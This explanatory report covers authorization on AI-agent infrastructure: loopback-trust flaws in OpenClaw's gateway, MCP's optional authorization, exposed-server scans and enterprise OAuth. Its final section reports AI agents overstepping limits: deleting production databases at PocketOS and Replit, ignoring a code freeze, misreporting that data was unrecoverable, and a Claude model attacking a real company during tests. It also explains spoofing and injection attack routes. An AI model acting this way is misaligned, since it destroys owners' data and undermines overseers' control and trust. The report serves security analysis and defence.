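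The agent's tools are behind one program, the *gateway*, which also connects the chat apps and the owner's other devices. According to *Network exposure*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway uses a single port, normally 18789, and by default listens only on the loopback address, which other computers cannot reach.

### How outside traffic became local

Until late January 2026, the gateway had its login switched off by default, according to Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*. That left loopback as the main protection. It works as long as every connection to the port starts on the owner's computer, but many people want to use their assistant from elsewhere. One way is to add a *reverse proxy*, a server that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to a program behind it. With the proxy and the gateway on one computer, a stranger could get in as follows:

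1. The stranger connects to the proxy's public address.
2. The proxy opens a second connection, over loopback, and copies the request into it. It normally adds an X-Forwarded-For header containing the stranger's real address.
3. The gateway uses that header only if it comes from a proxy the owner has listed. The list is empty by default, so the gateway uses the address of the second connection, 127.0.0.1.
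4. The gateway treats the stranger as a local client, which can let them past the login and get their device approved automatically.

The design error is in step 3. Ignoring the header was correct, because any caller can write one. But without it, the gateway had only the loopback address, which identified the last connection in the chain and not where the request had come from. The gateway still put this unknown caller in its most trusted category.

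Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told Krebs on Security (2026) that an intruder could read an exposed server's complete configuration file, including every credential the agent used. A cursory search had found hundreds of such servers. Published counts of exposed gateways vary widely, partly because a scan for open ports also counts gateways that require a password. Fogel and Cohen put a decoy gateway online, and attackers began probing it within minutes.

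### The January repair

*fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026) changed the rule on January 26. After that, the gateway treated a connection as local only if its address was local and it carried no forwarding headers from an unlisted proxy. If the owner had left the login off, the gateway refused connections with such headers. The change included an automated test that connects from 127.0.0.1 with a header naming an outside address and passes only if the gateway refuses the connection.

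Like the second version of Amazon's metadata service, the repair checks for a forwarding header. The header is good evidence of a proxy, but both checks miss forwarders that don't add one. SSH, for example, can carry a connection from a distant computer to the gateway's port without changing its contents, and OpenClaw still treats such connections as local. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* explains that this is intentional, because someone with ordinary SSH access to the computer can already read the gateway's secret token. That reasoning fails for SSH keys that allow forwarding but no commands, and OpenClaw now has a setting for owners who use such keys.

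### The same assumption in other code

The January change covered the gateway's main connection, a WebSocket, which stays open so both sides can send messages. Other parts of the program had their own versions of the check. One was in an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. The plugin receives new messages through a *webhook*, an address that another program calls when something happens.

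The webhook had a password but didn't check it on requests from a loopback address. If the webhook was behind a reverse proxy, a stranger could therefore send the agent made-up messages and reactions (OSV, *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87*, 2026). Because the agent takes instructions by chat, a made-up message could act as a command. Version 2026.2.12 required the password for loopback requests too, and a follow-up change made the webhook refuse any proxied request if no password was set. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published the flaw on March 5 as CVE-2026-29613 (NVD, *CVE-2026-29613 Detail*).

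Further repairs followed in other code:

- **Client addresses, version 2026.2.21.** Some proxies add to an incoming forwarding header instead of replacing it. Behind one of these, a caller could supply a false address and affect whether the gateway classified it as local, according to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026).
- **Browser connections, version 2026.3.11.** The gateway skipped its check on which website had opened a connection if the request had proxy headers. In the case that OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes, a page on an untrusted site could use the owner's login at the proxy to get administrator access.
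- **Canvas pages and login limits, version 2026.3.22.** Callers could put a loopback address in the forwarding header to get past the login for pages the agent creates, as OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) explains.
- **Device approval, version 2026.5.22.** Any forwarding header on a loopback connection now rules out automatic approval, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817*.

The gateway also trusted loopback as a destination. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a flaw in which the model could choose a loopback address and the gateway would send its own credentials there. A program other than the gateway could have been listening at that address.

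OpenClaw's developers could not correct the assumption in one place. They had to find each piece of code that based trust on an address, whereas Google could protect every application behind its access proxy by adding one rule to the proxy. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found a wider version of the problem in 57 advisories about files, sandboxes and browser tools. Each layer of the software treated its inputs as if they came from the operator, and failed when they didn't.

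The number of advisories is a poor measure of how many owners were at risk. The BlueBubbles flaw, for instance, affected only people who had installed the plugin and exposed its webhook through a proxy. A popular project also attracts more people looking for flaws. But the repairs show how long it can take to remove an assumption from a program, even after its developers have identified it.

### A header that any local program could write

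Some owners have the reverse proxy handle logins. The proxy checks who the user is and puts the user's name in a header. The gateway accepts that name if the request comes from an address on its list of trusted proxies. If the proxy runs on the same computer as the gateway, it connects from 127.0.0.1.

In February, the contributor mbelinky's *fix(gateway): require loopback proxy IP for trusted-proxy + bind=loopback* made the gateway require a loopback address on its list of trusted proxies when it listened only on loopback. Without one, the gateway had been silently refusing legitimate users. The change fixed that, but every other program on the computer also connects from 127.0.0.1, so a local program could skip the proxy, write the owner's name in the header and get the owner's access. OSV's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026), dated June 12, records this vulnerability.

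SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* describes a flaw in which the gateway checked that a request came from a listed address, but not whether it had come through the proxy. A local program could therefore pass as the proxy. An attacker first needed a way to run a program on the computer or send requests from it, so fewer people could use this flaw than the January one, which let outsiders pass as local programs.

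OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.5.18. The gateway now rejects these logins from loopback unless the owner turns on a setting called `allowLoopback`. OpenClaw warns that turning it on makes the gateway trust local programs as much as the proxy. SecureLayer7 recommends also requiring a header that only the proxy can produce, such as a signed statement. With a signature, the gateway would have evidence of who sent the request as well as where it came from.

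An owner with a proxy on the same computer can still turn on `allowLoopback` and skip the signed header, which brings back the old risk, but now the owner has to choose to do so. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026), the fix doesn't change OpenClaw's wider trust model, so OpenClaw still trusts installed plugins and logged-in operators unless another rule restricts them.

### What local callers can still do

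The gateway now requires a login by default, even on loopback, and setup creates a token for local programs. If no valid login method exists, the gateway refuses WebSocket connections. It returns an error to an unlisted proxy on the same computer instead of treating it as local.

When a local program logs in, the gateway still approves its first request to pair as a new device, and any later requests for a wider role, without asking the owner by default. OpenClaw says this is for convenience. Owners can turn it off with `autoApproveLocal: false`, which OpenClaw suggests for Macs with several users. For a device elsewhere on a private network, the gateway can connect back over SSH and compare cryptographic keys. OpenClaw's rule for these devices is that "reachability alone never approves".

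The shared token also gives full operator access to any program that sends it to the gateway's HTTP interface, even if the program requests less. If an owner gives the token to a script that only needs to send the agent a daily reminder, the script can also change the gateway's settings and approve new devices. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for callers that the owner trusts to different degrees.

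### A port, a socket and a pipe

Programs on one computer can communicate through a loopback port, a Unix socket or a pipe, and the loopback port is the most open of the three. A *Unix socket* works much like a network connection but has a file name instead of an address and port. File permissions can limit which user accounts may open it, and the operating system can report the caller's account to the service. A *pipe* is a channel that a program can create before it starts another program, which inherits one end. The pipe has no address for other programs to connect to.

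| | Loopback port | Unix socket | Private pipe to a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | Normally any program on the machine, under any account | Programs under accounts with permission to open it | The parent and child, and any program they give an end to |
| What identifies the caller | An address that all local programs share | A user account, reported by the operating system | Holding the other end |
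| Can a web page use it directly? | Often | No | No |
| Effect of a reverse proxy | Outsiders appear local | Outsiders appear to be the proxy's account | None, unless the parent or child forwards requests |

Malicious web pages can attack loopback ports even without a reverse proxy. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, describes an attack in which a page open in the owner's browser connects to the gateway. The browser rule that separates one website from another doesn't block WebSocket connections to localhost, and the gateway had exempted 127.0.0.1 from its limit on login attempts. The page's author could be anywhere, because the connection came from the owner's browser, a legitimate local program. OpenClaw now also limits failed logins from web pages that connect over loopback.

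The best defence of loopback trust is OpenClaw's argument about SSH, which also applies to ordinary local programs. A program running under the owner's account can usually read the token from disk, so requiring the token does little to keep it out. But this argument doesn't cover other users of the computer, web pages, or, as with Google's local proxy, a sandboxed agent that can open network connections but can't read the owner's files.

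A Unix socket solves part of this problem, because it can keep out other users and a web page can't open one. OpenClaw uses one on Macs for approving and running commands, which is particularly dangerous. OpenClaw's *macOS IPC* describes the socket as linking the service that receives the agent's commands to the Mac app. Only the owner's account can open the socket, and the app checks that the caller runs under the same account. OpenClaw says the caller must also use a secret token to answer a challenge within a short time limit.

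The extra token is useful because the account check can't tell the owner's programs apart. If a calendar app and a coding agent run under one account, the socket reports that account for both. The token is in a file, though, so it only helps against programs that can't read that file. An owner who wants to treat the two programs differently could run the agent under a separate account.

The ability to send a request through a private pipe can reasonably count as permission. Suppose the online shop's support agent starts a parcel-lookup program and communicates with it through a pipe. Only the agent's program holds the other end, because a developer wrote the code that way. A password would add almost nothing, since the agent's program would have to hold it too. The pipe resembles an object capability because a program can get it only by creating it or receiving it from another program. If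 the developer put the parcel lookup on a loopback port instead, every local script and perhaps every open web page could call it, even though nobody had chosen to give them access.

This depends on the pipe staying private. A parent can accidentally pass its end to a second child, and a hostile program under the same account may be able to take control of the parent. Pipes also don't suit every tool. OpenClaw's gateway, for example, has to serve phones, browsers and other computers, so it needs a network port and a login. MCP has a separate rule for local servers that communicate through pipes.

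A private pipe, like a workload certificate, identifies only the program that sent a request. That is enough if the parcel lookup can only read delivery statuses and the shop wants the agent to read them. If the developer later adds refunds to the same child program, it will also need to check whether each refund is allowed.

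## Model Context Protocol servers and optional authorization

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) started out mainly as a way to connect programs on one computer, often through private pipes. Such a pipe can replace a login because only the two programs it connects can use it. This helps explain why the MCP specification has never required servers to check who is calling. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main code libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many of the servers that developers build with these libraries now accept connections over a network, where no private pipe limits who can call them.

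### Listing and calling tools

Suppose the online shop puts an MCP server in front of its order, parcel and refund services, so that any AI application in the company can use them. The application contains an MCP client, which handles the connection. A refund takes four steps:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool takes. One entry might be `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount.
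2. The application adds this list to the model's input, along with the customer's email.
3. The model chooses `issue_refund` and writes the inputs: order 1182, 80 dollars.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those inputs. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the application passes to the model.

None of these steps needs a credential unless the server's developer adds one. Since the July 2026 revision, every request includes the client's name and version, but the client supplies both, so a hostile program can give any name.

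In the original kettle example, the agent learned about the refund service from the company's developer notes. An MCP server without a login gives the same information to anyone who sends `tools/list`. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that a stranger can use the list to find out what a server does and then call its tools. The list does not enlarge the set of reachable actions, $R(c)$, but the caller no longer has to discover them by trial and error.

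### The rule and its revisions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of March 2025 states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations," and the *Authorization* page for the revision of July 28, 2026 repeats the sentence word for word. Such specifications use capital letters for words with fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can depart from with good reason, and OPTIONAL leaves the choice to them.

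The conditions after that sentence have not changed either. A server that has authorization and uses HTTP SHOULD follow the specification's rules for OAuth, a system for delegating access. A server that communicates through a pipe SHOULD NOT follow them, and instead gets any credentials it needs from its environment, the settings it receives when the AI application starts it. Because the HTTP condition is only a recommendation, a developer can also protect a network server with a fixed key.

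The rules for servers that do use OAuth have become much stricter. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes up to November 2025, and the 2026 announcement covers the latest ones.

| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release, with no authentication requirements for remote servers |
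| March 2025 | Servers with authorization use OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | These servers must publish which system issues their tokens, and must reject tokens meant for other servers |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves with a document at a fixed web address, not by registering at each server |
| July 2026 | Clients must check where a login code came from before using it, and the project plans to remove open registration |

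Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, but that applies only to developers who have chosen to have authorization at all.

The specification gives no reason for making authorization optional. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of early rules to MCP's origins in local use. The rule makes sense for a local server connected by a pipe, since a browser login would add almost nothing. Some remote servers can also do without a login, such as one that only returns weather forecasts and has little to protect.

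Leaving authorization optional also made MCP easier to adopt. Padilla links the protocol's rapid spread to how little work it takes to turn an existing database or command shell into an MCP server. If the first release had required OAuth, a developer with a working 50-line script would also have had to set up a system for issuing tokens.

Many developers get that second system wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. At 114 of them, anyone could register a new client and choose the address that would receive its login codes. An attacker could register their own address and send a victim a link to the real login page. If the victim approved the request, the code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for access to the victim's account. The team tested only servers with open registration, so these 119 don't represent all servers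 that use OAuth. But a strict rule in 2024 would probably have led to many more faulty logins as well as fewer open servers.

Optional authorization becomes a problem when a server is moved to a setting where more people can reach it. A developer may write a server for one laptop, connected by a pipe, then switch it to HTTP so that colleagues can use it. Anyone on the network can now call the same tools, and the specification still doesn't require a login. The code was correct when the developer wrote it, as Hardy's compiler was. Popular hosting services also make it easy to put the server on the public internet. According to Padilla, they give each server a public web address and don't require authentication.

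### What scans of the internet found

Several teams have searched the internet for MCP servers. Imri Goldberg of the security company Knostic published an early count, *Exposing the Unseen*, in July 2025. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, published *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Zhou and colleagues ran further scans in 2026, as did Padilla.

| Scan | Date | Servers found | What the team checked | Result |
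|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | July 2025 | 1,862 | Sent `tools/list` to 119 of them | All 119 listed their tools without a login |
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 | Collected lists of tools and data | 11,379 listed at least one tool, and 687 seemed to offer control of the system |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | Recorded what kind of login each server used | 40.55% exposed tools without authentication |
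| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Ran security tests on 414 | 91.8% had no OAuth |

Goldberg's team found its servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and counted those that answered an opening handshake without a login. The 119 therefore exclude any server that required a login at that point, which makes the result less striking than it looks. Censys's figures have a similar bias, because all 12,520 services had completed a handshake with its probe.

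The study by Zhou and colleagues is the best guide to how common open servers are, because they also counted servers that demanded credentials. They started with 28,715 candidates from two search engines and kept the 7,973 that answered an MCP handshake in the right format. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the servers that authenticated callers, about half used OAuth and half used a fixed token or key.

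Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, including any that require a fixed key, so it is not the share of open servers. By the same measure, the figure for Zhou and colleagues would be 69.55%.

A server that lists a tool to a caller may still refuse to run it for them. Anthropic's developer documentation describes "lazy authentication", in which a server requires a login only when someone calls a tool. Goldberg and Censys could not tell these servers from fully open ones because they never called any tools, in Goldberg's case for ethical reasons.

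Censys also inferred what each service did from the names of its tools. About 90 of the 687 system-control services had tools with names such as `run_command`, so the classification is fairly reliable for those. Censys concluded that one of the most alarming servers, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", was most likely a decoy to attract attackers. It displayed what looked like API keys for 18 machines. Another server, apparently on someone's personal laptop, offered a full command shell and access to the clipboard. Nine services seemed to process payments, including one with a tool for creating payments.

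Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had mistakenly left out authentication, so anyone on the internet could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Unlike the other teams, Padilla tested how servers behaved. In one case, a request that pointed a tool at Amazon's metadata service took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to connect, though Padilla doesn't report that it returned credentials. An MCP server that fetches any address for its callers can become a forwarder like the one at Capital One.

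All these counts are snapshots. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. Censys's total passed 21,000 within about a week of its April count, but Censys had started scanning only on April 24, so much of the rise may come from finding servers that were already online.

None of these scans could reach private networks. People most often assume that anyone who can connect has permission on those networks, because a firewall is the usual reason for leaving out a login. The customer database was found only because its owner had put it on the internet by mistake. The same server behind a firewall would not appear in any of the four counts, though every agent on the company's network could still query it.

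### Servers that act with a stored login

The code of MCP servers gives some idea of what companies run internally. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 servers and found insecure authorization in 2,846, or 46.4%. Some had no checks. Others required one login, stored the result and reused it for every later caller, a flaw that Huang and colleagues call *caller identity confusion*.

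Suppose a manager at the shop connects an MCP server to the accounting software and logs in once, and the server stores the manager's token. The next day, the support agent calls the same server, which uses that token to fetch the company's accounts. The accounting software accepts the request because the token is genuine and comes from a known server. Its logs will show the manager's name, even though the support agent made the call.

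Huang and colleagues explain that developers build servers this way because MCP has no standard field that reliably identifies the person behind a call, and a language model may not pass that information along. The server keeps the login between calls so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each one.

The team wrote a program to find the flaw. It follows the code from a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looks for an authorization check along the way. For servers that store logins, it also runs some of the code to see whether a later call succeeds. The result describes published code, not how people have set it up. A server that one AI application starts through a private pipe has only one caller, so a stored login may do no harm. The team also looked for serious problems in 87 popular projects and found 8 in which an attacker might be able to run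 commands remotely.

A server can keep logins safely if it ties each one to a caller. For example, it would use the manager's accounting token only for requests that carry the manager's own MCP token. The March 2025 specification already required servers that log in to other companies' services to keep a secure mapping between the two kinds of token. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. But a server without authorization receives no MCP token, so it has nothing to tie the stored login to.

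### One sign-on for all the servers

When a server does use OAuth, it responds to a client's first request with an error that gives the location of the *authorization server*, the system that issues its tokens. The client opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves the connection. The authorization server then gives the client an *access token*, which must be included in every later request.

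Having each user approve each connection works well for one person with a few services. At a company with 200 employees and 12 MCP servers, it could mean 2,400 separate approvals, with each employee deciding what to approve. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) adds that employees can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and that security teams have no central record of who approved what. The post, dated June 18, 2026, announced that an extension intended to solve these problems was stable.

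The extension moves the decision to the company's *identity provider*, the central login system that employees already use. Suppose Alice, a clerk at the shop, wants her AI application to use the refund server:

1. Alice signs in to the application through the identity provider, which gives the client a signed ID token that says who she is.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests permission to use the refund server. The identity provider checks the shop's policy, for example whether clerks may use that server. If they may, it returns an *identity assertion*, a signed statement that Alice may use this server through this client. If not, the process ends here.
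3. The client sends the assertion to the refund server's authorization server, together with proof of its own identity.
4. The authorization server checks the signature and makes sure that the assertion is addressed to it, names the client that sent it, has not expired and is not a repeat. It then exchanges the assertion for an access token that works only at the refund server.
5. The client calls `issue_refund` and includes the access token. The refund server checks that the token is valid and that its authorization server issued it for this server, and then runs the tool.

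Alice signs in once and sees no approval screens. For another MCP server, the client repeats steps 2 to 5 without involving her. In the sample code in *Identity assertion*, a Model Context Protocol guide for programmers, the assertion and the access token each last five minutes.

The last check in step 5, called the *audience check*, protects against dishonest or hacked servers. Suppose Alice also uses a weather server run by a stranger, and it accepts tokens from the same authorization server as the refund server. Every time her client requests a forecast, the weather server receives a token that identifies her. Without the audience check, the stranger could send that token to the refund server and issue refunds as Alice. The check makes the refund server reject the token because it was issued for the weather server. The specification also bars servers from passing a client's token on to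 other services, so the refund server still needs its own credentials for the payment provider.

The identity provider can withdraw access by refusing to issue new assertions, but according to Anthropic's documentation, access tokens already in use stay valid until they expire. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension's documentation, is therefore a little too optimistic in describing the withdrawal as immediate. If the shop's tokens last an hour and Alice leaves the company at noon, her client could go on issuing refunds until almost one o'clock. Short-lived tokens cause users little inconvenience here, because the client can renew them without another login.

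### Who supports the extension, and what it leaves undecided

The extension works only if the identity provider, the AI application and the MCP server all support it. Okta was the first identity provider to add support. Aaron Parecki, who works at Okta, had proposed the extension a year earlier in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (2025). Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft added it to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The first MCP servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack followed.

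These are mostly large software companies that already had OAuth. According to Anthropic's documentation, the extension does nothing for a server with no login. Such a server never returns the error that prompts the client to get a token, so the client calls the tool without one. Even if the shop set up Okta perfectly, with a policy that only clerks may issue refunds, a refund server with no login would still pay anyone on the network.

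The extension also begins with a person signing in, so it doesn't suit a support agent that starts work on its own. For such programs, the March 2025 specification suggested another kind of OAuth login, in which the program uses its own credentials. Like a workload certificate, those credentials identify the agent but not the task.

The most important gap comes after the client gets its token. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) explains that the identity provider decides whether a user may connect a client to a server, and with what scope, but doesn't inspect the calls that follow. It doesn't control which tool the model picks or what inputs it writes. If a fraudster's email tricks Alice's AI application into refunding fifty other orders, each request will carry a genuine token in her name.

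*Scopes* can narrow this gap. A scope is a label on a token, such as `orders:read` or `refunds:write`, that limits what the token can be used for. The refund server could require `refunds:write` for `issue_refund` and reject tokens without it. The specification also allows the required scope to depend on the inputs, so the shop could require a special scope for refunds above $100. But the shop's developers would have to define the scopes and write the checks themselves. *AI Identity* notes that OAuth has no standard way to match scopes to what an agent can do.

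Scopes also offer less protection when nobody sees the request for them. If a token lacks a required scope, the server returns an error naming that scope, and the client can request a new token that includes it. In the usual OAuth process, that request may bring up an approval screen, where Alice might notice that her application is requesting permission to issue refunds. With the enterprise extension, the client goes back to the identity provider without opening a browser. If the shop's policy lets clerks issue refunds, the client gets the wider token automatically, even when the fraudster's email caused the request.

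### Tool names that a gateway can read

A company that can't change every MCP server may want to put a gateway in front of them to control which tools each caller may use. Service-mesh rules match requests by HTTP method and path, but with MCP over HTTP, a client sends every tool call as a POST request to the same address, so these rules can't distinguish reading an order from issuing a refund. Until July 2026, a gateway had to read the body of each message to find the tool's name, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains.

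The July 2026 revision requires clients to put this information in two headers as well. A refund request now includes these lines:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

Suppose the shop offers all 60 actions from the earlier example as MCP tools. The gateway identifies the support agent by its token or certificate and keeps an allowlist for it with the names of three tools, which read orders, check parcels and open tickets. The gateway refuses the agent's calls to the other 57. The shop can build this gateway with ordinary web software that contains no refund logic.

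As with any access proxy, the servers behind the gateway must refuse direct connections. The tool's name appears in both the header and the body of the message, so a hostile client could write `get_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. Either the gateway or the server has to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ.

It will also take time before gateways can rely on the headers. In Censys's April 2026 scan, only 0.7% of services reported the November 2025 version of the protocol, while 89.4% reported the March 2025 version. Some servers may have matched the version that Censys's probe used, so these figures could understate how many were up to date. Even so, gateways will still receive messages from clients that don't send the headers. A gateway can refuse those clients, which will break older applications, or keep reading the body of their messages.

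A tool's name may not reveal much about a call, either. Censys found 1,056 services with direct access to databases, and many advertised a tool that runs any command in the database language SQL. A caller could use the same tool to count yesterday's orders or to delete them all, so a gateway that checks only names has to allow both or neither. The shop would do better to replace such a tool with several narrow ones, as it could with the support agent's general HTTP tool.

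Even a narrow tool can do harm with the wrong inputs, and the inputs are still in the request body. If the shop lets the support agent issue refunds, the headers on the refund for the $80 kettle will be the same as those on fifty fraudulent refunds. To tell them apart, a gateway would have to read the order number and amount and check them against the task. Google and Cloudflare have designed systems that authorize individual actions in this way.

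MCP itself now has a simpler option for calls that a person can check. A server can respond to `issue_refund` with a question, such as whether to refund $80 on order 1182. The client shows the question to Alice and repeats the call with her answer attached. Supabase plans to use this before running queries that would delete data. But the client supplies the answer, so a hostile program that calls the server directly can attach its own "yes". The server still has to identify the client, and the shop has to trust that client to ask a person.

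## Incidents and tests in which agents used what they could reach

Scans can count tools without a login, but they can't show what AI agents do with access that nobody meant them to have. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of this, though their causes differ. At the consultancy McKinsey, some interfaces had no login. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent found a valid credential that allowed far more than its task required. At Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, an agent ignored a written ban on changes, which no software enforced. Only the McKinsey case is purely one of implicit authorization. Deleting PocketOS's data required a credential, and the Replit agent's permissions were wider than its instructions.

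### McKinsey: no login

Tens of thousands of McKinsey consultants use Lilli, the firm's internal AI platform. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall found 22 interfaces to Lilli that required no authentication, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The agent had no credentials, but it combined the open interfaces with other flaws and got into the production database the same day. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed all the open interfaces on March 2 (CodeWall, 2026).

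CodeWall reported that its agent could read and change the database. According to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, McKinsey told The Register that an outside forensic investigation had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party accessed client data. Both accounts could be true, since the agent may have been able to read the database without actually reading client data. However, CodeWall was looking for customers and did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

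Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the worst exposure was 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that shape Lilli's answers. Someone who changed them could have altered the advice every consultant got.

CodeWall built its agent to look for weaknesses, so this case is weak evidence of whether ordinary agents treat open access as permission. It shows that a large company did not require a login for part of an important internal tool, and that an automated caller could find the gap within a day. Rapid7 lists a similar flaw in Deloitte's AI Assist for Customer. Anyone who knew certain extra parameters could read the documents the assistant draws on, or add new ones that might contain a prompt injection. The service began requiring authentication on those interfaces on March 25, 2026.

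### PocketOS: a token for the whole account

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found a token for PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The company's founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the volume's backups were deleted too.

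Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. Its token was valid for everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or one environment. With a token for the staging environment only, the deletion would have failed. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway was partly to blame, because its process for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to pick.

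Railway's servers checked the token, so they did not accept just any caller. But nobody had given the token to the agent. Any program on the developer's computer that could read the file could act as the account's owner, so access to the file was still, in effect, permission to use the account.

The deletion disrupted PocketOS and its customers until Railway recovered the data. Crane reported the recovery in an April 27 post, which Tom's Hardware reproduces. Railway then changed its API so that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2026, note dated May 1).

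Railway already gave those 48 hours to people who deleted a volume through its web dashboard, but not to programs that deleted one through its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, and an employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Immediate deletion made more sense for tested scripts than for an agent that improvises its calls.

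A delay doesn't prevent an unauthorized deletion, but it limits the damage if someone notices in time. It also works only for actions that can be reversed. The online shop could restore a deleted order, but it could not take back a customer list that a fraudster had copied.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of tools. The conclusion that, with this server, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call. The server also offers no protection if an old account-wide token is still in a file the agent can read.

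### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent in a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reported that the agent had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

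The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and the restore worked, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, NDTV reported.

The freeze changed what the agent was meant to do, $A(c)$, but not what it could reach, $R(c)$. Replit's main fix was to separate development databases from production ones, so that the development agent can't reach production data. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking their live code. A user who wants a freeze can choose that setting instead of relying on the model to keep following an instruction.

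The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. The agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

### A real company mistaken for a test target

The best evidence on how models interpret access comes from Anthropic's security tests, because Anthropic could re-run them with small changes. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident, from January.

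In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. As at Replit, the only barrier was what the model had been told. Weak security also contributed, since some of the systems the models got into had weak passwords or no authentication.

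Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its assigned target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized the company as real, but it still assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names nearly matched and it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. The model attacked the company in four runs of the test. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

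Anthropic then re-ran the model from points in the middle of this incident, each time changing one thing that it saw:

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as changing data or trying to get past a login | Total that acted on the real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
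| A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none. In its reasoning, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorization in only 1.5% of re-runs. When asked directly whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. So this model treated access as permission unless it saw information indicating otherwise.

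The zero in the last row is uncertain. The percentages would fit 48 runs per condition, and with that many runs, a true rate of up to about 6% could plausibly have produced no cases. The position of a warning may also affect how well it works. In re-runs of a different incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, a statement had much less effect when Anthropic inserted it earlier in the transcript than in the most recent turn. A freeze announced at the start of a long coding session may therefore be less effective than Anthropic's note.

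The conditions were unusual because Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something and had switched off its products' usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but PocketOS and Lemkin were using their agents for ordinary work.

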